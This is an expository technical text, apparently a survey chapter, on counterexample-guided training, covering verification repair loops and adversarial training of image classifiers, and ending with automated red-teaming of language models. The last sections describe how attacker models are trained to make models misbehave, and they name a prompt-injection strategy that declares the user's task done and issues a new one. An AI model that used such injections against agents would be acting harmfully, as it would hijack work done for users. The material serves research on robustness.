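For convex problems, we can bound how much slack raises J, the quantity the learner is minimizing. Suppose some parameter setting scores at least s on every input. Mixing it with the best solution, in the proportions δ/s and 1 − δ/s, gives a setting that scores at least δ on every input. A slack of δ therefore raises J by at most δ/s times the difference in J between the two original settings. In the one-parameter model, θ = 2 scores at least 1 on every input and has a J that is 1 higher than the best solution's, so a slack of 0.1 raises J by at most 0.1. Mutapcic and Boyd use the same mixing to remove the small violations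 that a threshold leaves.

Sometimes no solution has enough slack. If a specification requires two outputs to be exactly equal, a natural satisfaction function is minus the absolute difference between them, which never exceeds zero. Or suppose θ in the one-parameter model may not exceed 1.05. Then θ = 1 satisfies the specification, but no permitted θ scores 0.1 on x = 1. A learner that requires δ = 0.1 will find no solution once x = 1 is on the list. This failure rules out only solutions with that much slack, so the developer has to try again with a smaller δ.

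At least one recent CEGIS loop uses slack. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) describes a loop that learns a certificate that nearby trajectories of a dynamical system converge. Its learner tries to satisfy the constraint at every stored point by a fixed positive margin. The paper's termination result assumes that a solution exists and covers only a finite grid of inputs, and the limit on the number of rounds, in the paper's words, "can be enormous". The result also doesn't cover the implemented learner, which takes a set number of steps per round and may stop before it has corrected the violations at the stored points.

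With enough slack, the loop doesn't need to search for counterexamples. Suppose the score changes by at most K per unit of input, and every input is within η of a grid point. A model that scores at least Kη at every grid point then scores at least zero everywhere. In the one-parameter model, using the ten points 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 with a slack of 0.05 gives θ = 1 in a single step.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses this approach when new unsafe states appear in a controlled system. It repairs the last layer of the network that serves as the safety certificate, in one step and without repeatedly searching for counterexamples. The drawback is the size of the grid. With ten points per dimension, it has 100,000 points for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 10⁷⁸⁴ for a 28-by-28-pixel image.

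### The perceptron

Linear classifiers have a far better limit, which doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The *perceptron*, a learning rule from the 1950s, classifies an input x by the sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights. The correct label y is +1 or −1, so the satisfaction function is y(w·x). Whenever the classifier gets an input wrong, the learner adds yx to w.

Suppose that no input is longer than B, and that some weight vector u of length 1 scores at least γ on every input. Because u has length 1, γ is also the smallest margin that u has on any input. Start from w = 0 and count the mistakes, k:

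1. Each update raises w·u by at least γ, so after k mistakes w·u is at least kγ.
2. Each update raises the squared length of w by at most B². The update adds B² at most from the new input itself, and the cross term 2y(w·x) is zero or negative because the classifier was wrong. So after k mistakes the length of w is at most B√k.
3. Since u has length 1, w·u cannot exceed the length of w. Therefore kγ ≤ B√k, which gives k ≤ (B/γ)².

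With B = 1 and γ = 0.1, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, however many weights it has. This bound holds whichever counterexamples the search returns, even the mildest. The learner doesn't need γ as an input. It also doesn't store its counterexamples, so it may fail on an old one again, which counts as another mistake.

The perceptron limit is much lower than the volume limit because every update moves w towards a solution, while the volume argument shows only that the loop never returns to the neighborhood of an earlier model. Both arguments require a solution with a positive margin. If the best possible γ is zero, the perceptron limit is infinite.

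### When the worst violation is enough

Without slack or a threshold, the question is whether searching for the worst violation makes the loop end with the specification exactly satisfied. Boetius and colleagues give these answers:

| Model | Inputs covered by the specification | Search | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, or network with no nonlinear steps | Bounded region with flat sides | Worst violation | Yes |
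| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron | Box | Worst violation, at a corner if several inputs tie | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst violation | Left open |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst violation | No |
| Any of these | Any | First violation found | No |

The two positive results, which also assume linear conditions on the output, both hold because the worst violation occurs at a corner of the input region. If the score is linear in the input, its lowest value over a region with flat sides is at a corner. A single neuron's score is not linear, but it only rises or only falls as any one input increases, so its lowest value over a box is also at a corner. Such regions have finitely many corners, and a corner the learner has fixed can't be a counterexample again, so the loop ends after at most one repair per corner. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so this limit can also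 be huge.

The counterexample for unbounded inputs is a small model with one parameter, θ. Its two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x), must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. Any θ of −1 or less works. But the learner minimizes the first output, so it picks a θ of 0 or more. The search then returns some x at or above θ, the learner moves θ to at least x + 1, and both keep growing, which takes θ further from the solution at −1.

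Choosing the worst violation doesn't help here, because every violation in this run has a severity of 1. The volume argument fails because θ is not confined to a ball. If θ had to stay between −100 and 100, the learner would run out of positive values after at most 201 rounds and would have to choose −1.

Boetius and colleagues could not settle the case that matters most in practice, a neural network with bounded inputs. The worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change, so an argument that counts corners doesn't work. The example in which inputs grow without limit doesn't apply either, because the inputs are bounded.

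If the weights stay inside a ball, a ReLU network with bounded inputs has a finite L, so by the volume argument the worst violation must fall below any given ε after finitely many rounds. This doesn't establish whether the worst violation ever reaches zero.

For models in general, training on the worst violation in each round need not end. Suppose a model with two parameters, a and b, outputs a − 2bx + x², which must be at least zero for every x from −1 to 1. For b in that range, the worst input is x = b, where the output is a − b². In each round, the learner picks the (a, b) closest to (0, 1) that satisfies the conditions from all stored counterexamples. The worst violation falls from 1 to 0.16 to 0.0002 in the first three rounds, but the loop never ends. Each stored counterexample gives a linear condition with rational coefficients, so every model the learner produces has rational parameters.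 The closest model that meets the full specification has a b that solves 2b³ + b = 1, which has no rational solution, so the learner never reaches it. This model is not a neural network, so the example doesn't settle the open case, but it shows that bounded inputs and a perfect search for the worst violation don't guarantee that the loop ends.

Later papers do not settle whether the repair loop always ends. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop is not guaranteed to end in general, but uses it because it has worked in practice. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves that its repair procedure ends, but assumes a limited number of time steps and finitely many branches at each step. Those assumptions remove the infinite choice that makes the open case hard.

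### What happened in experiments

Boetius and colleagues also tested how much the choice of search matters for real networks. They ran the same verifier in two modes, one that stops at the first violation and one that continues until it finds the worst. They also tried two falsifiers, a gradient-based attack and SpecAttack from the SpecRepair tool, switching to the first-violation verifier once the falsifier found nothing more. Every search returned a single counterexample and the learner was always the same, so differences in the results come from which counterexamples the learner received and how long they took to find.

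The networks were the aircraft and digit classifiers, a 20-neuron network that predicts whether two particles will collide, and small networks that help to look up numbers in a database index. This is the share of repairs that succeeded within the time limit (three hours for the first two groups and one hour for the others):

| Networks | Repairs attempted | Worst violation | First violation | Gradient attack first | SpecAttack first |
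|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 82.5% | 100% | Found no counterexamples | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Database index | 50 | 92% | 92% | 94% | 90% |
| Collision detection | 100 | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% |

On the aircraft and digit networks, the longer searches for the worst violation usually added more time than they saved by reducing the number of rounds. The only failures in these two groups were worst-violation runs that hit the time limit. On the two groups of smaller networks, the two modes usually finished within 30 seconds of each other, and runs failed because the learner sometimes couldn't fix the counterexamples it had.

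The gradient attack was the fastest method in 70% of the digit repairs. Accepting the verifier's first violation was fastest in 26%, and searching for the worst violation was never fastest. The attack ran about ten times as fast as the verifier and could find more severe violations, so it sometimes saved rounds as well as time. The tool Hyperlyve uses a related compromise, in which it takes any counterexample and moves it to the worst point nearby.

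A fast falsifier doesn't always help this much. On the aircraft networks, SpecAttack was also about ten times as fast as the verifier, and it often reduced the number of rounds. But the overall gain was smaller than this would suggest. SpecAttack sometimes increased the number of rounds, and sometimes the verifier took longer to check the final repaired network. On the digit networks, which have 784 inputs, SpecAttack was no faster than the verifier and tended to find milder violations. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

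None of the failed repairs looked like a loop that would never end. This is not very surprising, because the experiments did not run the same loop as the impossibility proof. The learner used a slack of 0.0001, which would end the one-parameter example within 10,000 repairs. For most of the networks, the first-violation mode also stopped only at violations beyond a small threshold. These safeguards explain why the loop can't run forever, at least when the weights stay bounded, but not why it needs so few rounds. Boetius and colleagues leave that question to future work.

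Boetius and colleagues' theory was more useful for the second stage of the database index, which consists of linear regression models with a single input. For these models, the worst violation of each condition is always at one end of its interval, so the learner can impose the condition at both ends and solve the whole problem at once, without a loop. They compared this method with two loops: SpecRepair, with at most two repairs, and Ouroboros, with at most five. Ouroboros adds counterexamples to the training data and refits the model.

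| Method | Success with an allowed error of 100 places | Success with an allowed error of 150 places |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Both ends at once | 72% | 97% |

The direct method finds a solution whenever one exists with a slack of 0.01, so 28% of the models could not have met the stricter specification with that slack. Of the models that could, SpecRepair failed to repair about a fifth and Ouroboros more than half. Ouroboros probably did worst because it treats a counterexample as one more data point. A regression fit minimizes the average error, so it can leave a large error on the input the search just found.

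## Attack strength and margin in adversarial training

Adversarial training also minimizes an average, so a severe violation no longer guarantees that the updated network lies far from the current one. Attack strength still matters a great deal, but stronger attacks aren't always better. One-step attacks can leave a network with no robustness, while long training on strong attacks lowers accuracy on ordinary images and eventually robustness too.

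### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

In symbols, the objective of Mądry and colleagues is

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the image, S is the set of permitted changes, and E is the average over the data. For CIFAR10, S usually lets each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to ε = 8. L is usually the *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is 0.69 when that probability is one half and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

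The inner maximization searches for a counterexample, and the outer minimization trains the model. The simplest search is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). It computes how the loss changes with each color value, then moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this single step would find the exact maximum.

A neural network's loss is curved, so *projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

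1. Start from the image plus a random permitted change.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image.
3. Move every value up or down by a small step α, following the sign of its gradient.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 on CIFAR10. A pixel value that is 100 in the original image and starts at 103 might go to 105 and 107, then stay at 108, the limit. The model is then updated once, in the ordinary way, on the altered image with its correct label. Because every attack step needs its own gradient, training takes several times as long as usual.

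### Danskin's theorem and its limits

The update treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the network also changes which image is worst. *Danskin's theorem* explains why this can still work. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss that any permitted change can cause. If a single change δ* causes that loss, and the loss is smooth in θ, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y),

where both gradients are with respect to θ. For a small update, the shift in the worst input has a negligible effect, so the learner can ignore it.

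Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because common components make the loss non-smooth at some points and PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on a non-smooth point, and that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update at least reduces the loss there. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be zero at a point that is not a true maximum, which would stop progress. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) grants that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, but observes that training on the points PGD finds works well in practice.

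A more serious problem arises when several changes tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any of the tied inputs lowers φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Mądry and colleagues had proved that moving along the gradient raises φ, then inferred that moving the opposite way lowers it. With ties, both directions can raise it.

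*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a small example. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and the update lowers θ to, say, −0.1, which raises the worst loss from 0 to 0.1.

In that example θ = 0 was already optimal, but ties can also lead to a bad update when improvement is possible. Suppose two altered images tie, and their losses have gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) in a model with two parameters. A small step of size t against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5t but raises the second by 3t, so the worst loss goes up. A step in the direction (−1, 0) lowers both by t.

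Near-ties seem to be common. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack on each image, the runs reached almost equal losses at widely separated points. Exact ties are presumably rare, and without one the theorem still holds for a small enough update. But real updates have a fixed size, which may be too large.

Latorre and colleagues propose a different update that takes the ties into account. On CIFAR10 it raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But they also report that PGD training still does better on networks that combine ReLU units and batch normalization, both very common, and that current theory can't explain why. They therefore refute a justification for training on the worst input, but don't show that the practice is bad.

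### High loss without a mistake

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attack should not maximize cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the learner can push down the error by minimizing it. But the attack raises this bound, and a high upper bound doesn't imply that the model has made a mistake.

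An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can miss a counterexample when there are more than two classes. Suppose a network with ten classes is given two altered versions of an image. On the first, it assigns 11% to the correct label, 9% to one other label and 10% to each of the remaining eight, so it classifies the image correctly with a loss of 2.21. On the second, it assigns 49% to the correct label and 51% to one other label, so it misclassifies the image with a loss of only 0.71. The attack selects the first version because its loss is higher, even though only the second is a counterexample. This can't happen with two classes, because the loss then rises whenever probability shifts from the correct label to the wrong one.

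BETA, an alternative to standard PGD, maximizes the wrong label's score minus the right label's score. It runs one search for each wrong label and keeps the result with the largest difference, so in effect it looks for the most severe violation rather than the highest loss. If the search were exact, it would find a misclassification whenever one existed. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy, so its objective differs from the attack's. With ten classes, BETA runs nine searches per image, which takes a lot of compute.

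### Catastrophic overfitting: attacks that are too weak

Mądry and colleagues also trained a large CIFAR10 network on FGSM inputs. It classified 90.3% of ordinary test images correctly and 95.1% of images altered by FGSM, but 0.0% of images altered by PGD. It did better on FGSM images than on ordinary ones because it had learned something about the attack. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the pattern of the change can reveal the label.

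In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure *catastrophic overfitting* and showed that small details of the attack determine whether it happens. They trained CIFAR10 networks with ε = 8, then tested each with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
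| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. It matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported, but PGD training with the same speed-ups is 4.6 points better. One-step training is still faster, and for some developers the time saved may be worth that difference.

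The collapse is sudden. In a run that *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, accuracy under PGD plunged around the thirteenth pass through the data, just as accuracy under FGSM jumped. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to *gradient masking*, in which the gradient no longer helps find inputs on which the network fails. Suppose the loss rises as the image changes by up to 4, then falls again by the time the change reaches 8. FGSM goes straight to 8, where the network is correct, while PGD stops at the peak on the way. Training on FGSM inputs lowers the loss at 8 but has no direct effect on the peak.

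Wong and colleagues suggest that the networks that failed were trained on too narrow a set of changes. A step of 8 from the original image moves every value by exactly 8, which is the limit, and a step of 16 from a random start also always ends at the limit. A step of 10 from a random start often ends short of it. But *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a step of 7 from the original image works as well as the random start. Every value still moves by the same amount, so variety can't be the whole explanation, and the smaller average size of the change seems to matter more. With the smaller step, though, the network never trains on the largest permitted changes.

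Training with random starts still collapses when ε is larger, as *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) notes. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) prevents the collapse by giving each image its own step size. *SORA* (2026) still uses plain FGSM training as a baseline for measuring how well newer one-step methods avoid the collapse, so this failure remains the main obstacle to adversarial training with little compute.

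### Robust overfitting: training too long on strong attacks

PGD training has a slower failure, which researchers call *robust overfitting*. Accuracy under attack on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls for the rest of training, even as accuracy on the training images keeps improving. In experiments by Robey and colleagues, a PGD-trained network classified 45.9% of test images correctly under 40-step PGD at its best point and 39.5% at the end of training.

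Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, blame the hardest training images. They recorded each image's loss under attack, averaged it over the whole of training, and ranked the images. They then trained new networks on 10,000 CIFAR10 images at a time, with equal numbers from each class:

- With the 10,000 easiest images, PGD training showed no robust overfitting.
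- With 10,000 random images, it showed the usual decline.
- With the 10,000 hardest, training failed and the overfitting was more severe.

Ordinary training on the hardest images gave reasonable test accuracy, so these images had some value. But some were ambiguous or mislabeled, and a network must distort its decision boundary to fit a wrong label over a whole region around an image.

Liu and colleagues also trained on the full dataset and tracked the loss on ten groups of images, sorted by difficulty. The loss on the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the losses on the harder groups fell fastest, while error under attack on test images rose. This timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because many other things change late in training. The experiment with subsets is stronger evidence because they chose the training images themselves. In a further test, they added images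 in order from easiest to hardest. The extra images helped only if training stopped early.

Robey and colleagues explain the decline differently, arguing that the attack maximizes the wrong quantity. When they trained a network with ten-step BETA, its accuracy under 40-step PGD fell only from 45.2% at its best to 45.0% at the end of training. Its best result was no better than what PGD training with early stopping achieved. The two explanations may be compatible. Liu and colleagues find that the methods that prevent robust overfitting all avoid fitting the hard examples in some way, and BETA could do this by choosing inputs with a lower cross-entropy loss.

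### Friendly adversarial training

If the hardest inputs do damage, the learner could train on milder ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, propose *friendly adversarial training*, which uses the input x′ that solves this problem:

minimize L(θ, x′, y) over the permitted x′, subject to L(θ, x′, y) − min over labels k of L(θ, x′, k) ≥ ρ

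The condition requires the network to score some wrong label above the right one by at least ρ, so x′ is a real counterexample. Among such counterexamples, the method picks the one with the lowest loss. If the search finds none, the learner trains on the altered image with the highest loss, as in standard training.

The method runs PGD and stops τ steps after the network first makes a mistake. With τ = 0 it stops at the first mistake, and with τ equal to the maximum number of steps it is ordinary PGD training. As τ grew, accuracy on ordinary images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose at first and leveled off at around τ = 2.

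Zhang and colleagues attribute this to classes overlapping inside the network. When PGD runs to the end, altered images from one class can land among the ordinary images of another, and the learner must then separate overlapping classes. In a two-class experiment, they plotted the outputs of a late layer and found the classes heavily mixed after 20 steps of PGD, but much less so when PGD stopped at the model's first mistake.

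A friendly counterexample is mild, but the network still misclassifies it, unlike the result of a weak attack. Friendly training stops the PGD search early only once it has found a failure, and otherwise runs the full search. After catastrophic overfitting, FGSM returns inputs that the network classifies correctly, so training on them doesn't correct any mistakes.

### Max-margin training

A counterexample can be mild because its loss is low or because it is close to the original image. *MMA Training* (2018) trains models to increase each image's margin, its distance from the nearest misclassified input, instead of reducing the worst loss within a fixed distance ε. Suppose ε is 8, and two images have margins of 2 and 12. Standard training pushes the first image far past the boundary and finds no counterexample within ε of the second. Max-margin training uses the nearest boundary point for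 each image.

The nearest counterexample is a natural input to train on because it shows where the boundary has to move. The satisfaction function is zero at the boundary, so an update that raises it there by a small amount moves the boundary outward by about that amount divided by the function's slope. A severe counterexample deep inside the wrong region gives less direct information about the boundary, and lowering its loss may leave the margin unchanged. However, once an image's margin exceeds ε, the network already meets the specification around that image, and a larger margin helps only against changes larger than the specification covers.

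### Geometry-aware reweighting

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) keeps the strongest input PGD finds for each image but changes how much each image counts. It estimates an image's margin by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify it, out of a maximum of K. The weight is

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

and the method rescales the weights within each batch so that they add up to one. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that fails after three steps has a weight of 0.98 before rescaling, one that fails after five has 0.5, and one that fails after seven has 0.02. All images count equally at first, because κ means little before the network has learned a sensible boundary.

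The argument for the method is that networks lack the capacity to fit every altered image. Networks that easily fit all the ordinary training images still made errors on altered ones after 100 passes through the data, so it makes sense to focus their capacity on images near the boundary. The paper also offers a third explanation of robust overfitting, that late in training a large majority of safe images outweighs the few vulnerable ones.

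This advice is hard to reconcile with that of Liu and colleagues, who advise against fitting the hardest images. The two measures of difficulty differ, but an image that fails after one step will usually have a high average loss too.

### Which gains survive stronger attacks

The geometry-aware paper compares the methods on a large network trained on CIFAR10. The PGD+ attack runs 40 steps from each of five random starting points, which makes it considerably stronger than a single 20-step run.

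| Training method | Ordinary images | 20-step PGD | PGD+ | PGD+ at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 86.9% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 46.1% |
| Friendly | 89.2% | 51.2% | 46.1% | 45.8% |
| Geometry-aware | 85.8% | 57.8% | 55.6% | 50.3% |
| Both combined | 88.6% | 56.2% | 53.5% | 47.5% |

The first three columns of results are for the best network saved during training. Friendly training appears almost as robust as standard training under 20-step PGD, but it is five points worse under the stronger attack. At the end of training the gap is only 0.3 points, mainly because standard training has overfitted by then. The original claim that friendly training does not reduce robustness came from comparing networks at the end of training.

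Friendly training gives a better result when it modifies TRADES, a method that trains on both the original and the altered images. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary images rose from 84.9% to 86.6%. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 55.3% under 100-step PGD, and from 54.5% to 54.3% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares the scores of labels instead of using cross-entropy. Both losses are within the variation between runs. The gain in ordinary accuracy is therefore solid, but the loss of robustness depends on the base method and on when training stops.

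The geometry-aware gain is more doubtful. It shrinks from 5.9 points to 4.3 under the stronger version of PGD, and by the paper's own account the method is not equally robust to all other attacks. The ten-class example from Robey and colleagues suggests a possible reason. Training does little to make the network confident on images with almost no weight, so its outputs on them may be nearly uniform. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can then select a high-loss input that the network still classifies correctly over one it misclassifies.

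*AutoAttack*, a suite of four attacks, is a standard tougher test. Liu and colleagues used it and concluded that methods that emphasize fitting hard examples do not achieve true robustness. BETA also works well as a test: 30 steps of it came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading networks. The most robust of these networks, from 2023, classified 70.7% of CIFAR10 images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached under PGD in 2017.

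### When milder counterexamples help

Early in training, the network fails on almost everything, and the most severe failures may be impossible to fix together. A *curriculum* starts with milder examples and makes them harder over time. Friendly training does this without a schedule, because PGD needs more steps to find a mistake as the network improves. On CIFAR10, Zhang and colleagues compared it with two earlier curricula, CAT, which increases the number of PGD steps during training, and DAT, which controls how close each attack comes to converging.

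| Training method | Ordinary images | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| CAT | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| DAT | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly, ε = 8 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, ε = 16 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

Starting with milder counterexamples doesn't reliably make a network more robust. CAT barely improved robustness to PGD attacks and reduced ordinary accuracy. Friendly training improved only ordinary accuracy at the usual ε, but it improved robustness when training allowed changes twice as large as those in the test. Standard adversarial training can't easily use such a large ε, because it broke down on a smaller network once ε exceeded about 15. Milder counterexamples helped friendly training because they let the network learn from a larger set of permitted changes.

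Limited network capacity is another reason to choose milder examples. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same networks classified images accurately after ordinary training. Larger networks had lower loss on PGD inputs. A developer with a large network therefore has less reason to avoid strong attacks, unless accuracy on ordinary images matters more than a small gain in robustness.

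## Diversity: covering different kinds of failure

The attacks on image classifiers in the last section could alter a picture in countless ways, but every alteration was a small change to its color values. A classifier that withstands these attacks may still fail when someone rotates the picture. Language models can fail in many more ways, and repeatedly training on one of them may leave the others uncorrected or make them worse.

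### Why a search repeats itself

A search for the most severe violation tends to return the same kind of failure until the model changes. Suppose a model fails in ten ways, one of them slightly more severe than the rest. A thousand searches would then return a thousand examples of that one failure. Retraining after every search would prevent this, but updating a language model takes a lot of computation, so developers usually collect many examples before each update.

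Automated red-teaming can also reduce the diversity of counterexamples. Developers often train the attacker with reinforcement learning, which makes higher-reward outputs more likely, and they usually reward it for making the defender misbehave. Once the attacker finds a trick that works, attempts that use it earn more reward than new ideas, most of which fail. Training therefore makes the trick more common and new ideas rarer, a problem known as *mode collapse*. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three runs in which the spread of the attacks fell to about 62% of its starting value while their success rate rose.

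In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained several attackers against Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. The attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning collapsed to almost identical prompts, which drew a toxic response from Gemma-2b 98% of the time. On ten other models, the same prompts worked 91% of the time on one and never on the other nine.

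### Ten kinds of failure

Suppose a model has ten equally common kinds of failure, and training on one example of a kind fixes that kind completely. Training on a batch with one failure of each kind fixes the model in one round, while training on one failure per round takes ten rounds, because each search finds a kind that hasn't been fixed yet.

Now suppose the developer draws failures at random from the original model and retrains only at the end. The first draw always gives a new kind, but when only one kind is still missing, each draw has a one-in-ten chance of finding it. Finding all ten kinds takes 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 29, draws on average. Ten random draws cover only 6.5 kinds on average.

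The comparison depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Kinds of failure | One of each, in one batch | One new kind per round | Random draws from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, equally common | 10 examples, 1 round | 10 examples, 10 rounds | About 29 examples |
| Two families of five, where one example cures a whole family | 2 examples, 1 round | 2 examples, 2 rounds | 3 examples |
| Ten, but the search returns one of them 90% of the time | 10 examples, 1 round | 10 examples, 10 rounds | About 255 examples |
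| Ten, but one makes up only 0.1% of failures | 10 examples, 1 round | 10 examples, 10 rounds | About 1,000 examples |

Choosing diverse counterexamples saves very little if training on one kind of failure also fixes others. But when one kind is rare, or the search favors another, randomly drawn counterexamples mostly repeat kinds of failure already covered.

Whether the rare kind is worth finding depends on the goal. The nine common kinds make up 99.9% of failures, and covering them takes about 25 random draws on average. That may satisfy a developer who cares about the average failure rate, but it doesn't meet a specification that must hold on every input, and an attacker can search for the rare kind. Training on one new kind per round still leaves the rare one hard to find, because once the other nine are gone, random testing takes about 1,000 times as many trials to find a failure as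 it did at the start.

### When training on one kind worsens another

Fixing one kind of failure can also bring back another, which the example assumes never happens. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) show this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They prove that for one simple task, no classifier can resist both attacks that change every feature of an input slightly and attacks that change a few features a lot.

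For example, in one version of the task, each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all of them gives the right label about 98% of the time.

An attacker can defeat a classifier that relies on the strong feature by flipping that feature, and one that relies on the weak features by shifting them all by 0.04. Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help. If the attacker flips the strong feature of inputs from the positive class and raises all the weak features of inputs from the negative class by 0.04, the two sets of altered inputs have exactly the same distribution. A classifier can't tell which class they came from, so its error rates on the two sets add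 up to 100%. Averaged over the two attacks, the error is at least 50%, which is no better than giving every input the same label.

The conflict is milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR10) on several types of attack at once. Their "max" strategy trains on whichever attack causes the highest loss on each image, and "avg" trains on all of them. Networks trained with "max" usually misclassified an extra 5 to 10% of images compared with networks trained on a single type. The result was much worse on MNIST when the attacks included three different limits on the size of the change. The network appeared robust to all three, but much of that was gradient masking, and its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that don't use gradients.

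*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* improves on both strategies by changing the search. Its attack tries one step of each type from the current image, keeps the step that raises the loss most, and repeats, instead of running a separate attack for each type. Accuracy against all three types rose from 40.6% to 47.0% on CIFAR10 and from 42.1% to 58.4% on the digits. This gain comes from a stronger search rather than a better objective, because the "max" strategy would already return the worst change of any type if every separate attack found its true maximum.

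Covering each type separately can still leave gaps, because an attacker can combine types. Tramèr and Boneh found that mixing a small rotation with slight changes to every pixel makes a stronger attack than either alone.

### Ways of finding different failures

If the input is a short list of numbers, a search can divide the input space into regions and look for one counterexample in each, as the repair tool Hyperlyve does. But the regions may not match the kinds of failure, since one kind can extend across many regions and several kinds can occur in the same region.

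Text has no obvious regions, so *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses categories instead. It keeps an archive in the form of a grid, with risk categories such as cybercrime along one side and attack styles along the other. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how the archive fills up:

1. The method picks a stored prompt and a cell of the grid for the new prompt.
2. A language model rewrites the stored prompt to fit that cell.
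3. A preference model compares the new prompt with the one already in the cell, and the archive keeps the better one.

A strong attack in one cell can't replace a weaker attack in another. Reusing stored prompts also saves effort, since a prompt that works for planning a crime may need only small changes to work for hacking. But developers have to choose the categories in advance, so a failure that fits none of them has no cell, and the number of cells limits how many prompts the archive holds.

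Another approach rewards the attacker for novelty. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), the attacker makes a series of attempts at the same goal. Each attempt after the first earns a bonus equal to 1 minus its similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. The similarity measure focuses on style because attacks had still read much alike even when their goals varied.

Novelty rewards are hard to balance against success. Lee and colleagues trained an attacker with a novelty reward, and it found no prompt that worked on Gemma-2b. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues report that adding a diversity reward sometimes made attacks both more varied and more successful, but that it made training less stable and ruined some runs. The more successful of their trained attackers also tended to produce more diverse attacks,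 so success and diversity don't always conflict.

Attackers can also earn a novelty reward just by rewording an old trick or adding irrelevant text. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *PIPETTE* by comparing strategies instead of wording. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other data that a language model reads while working for a user. One strategy is to announce that the user's task is finished and then give a new one.

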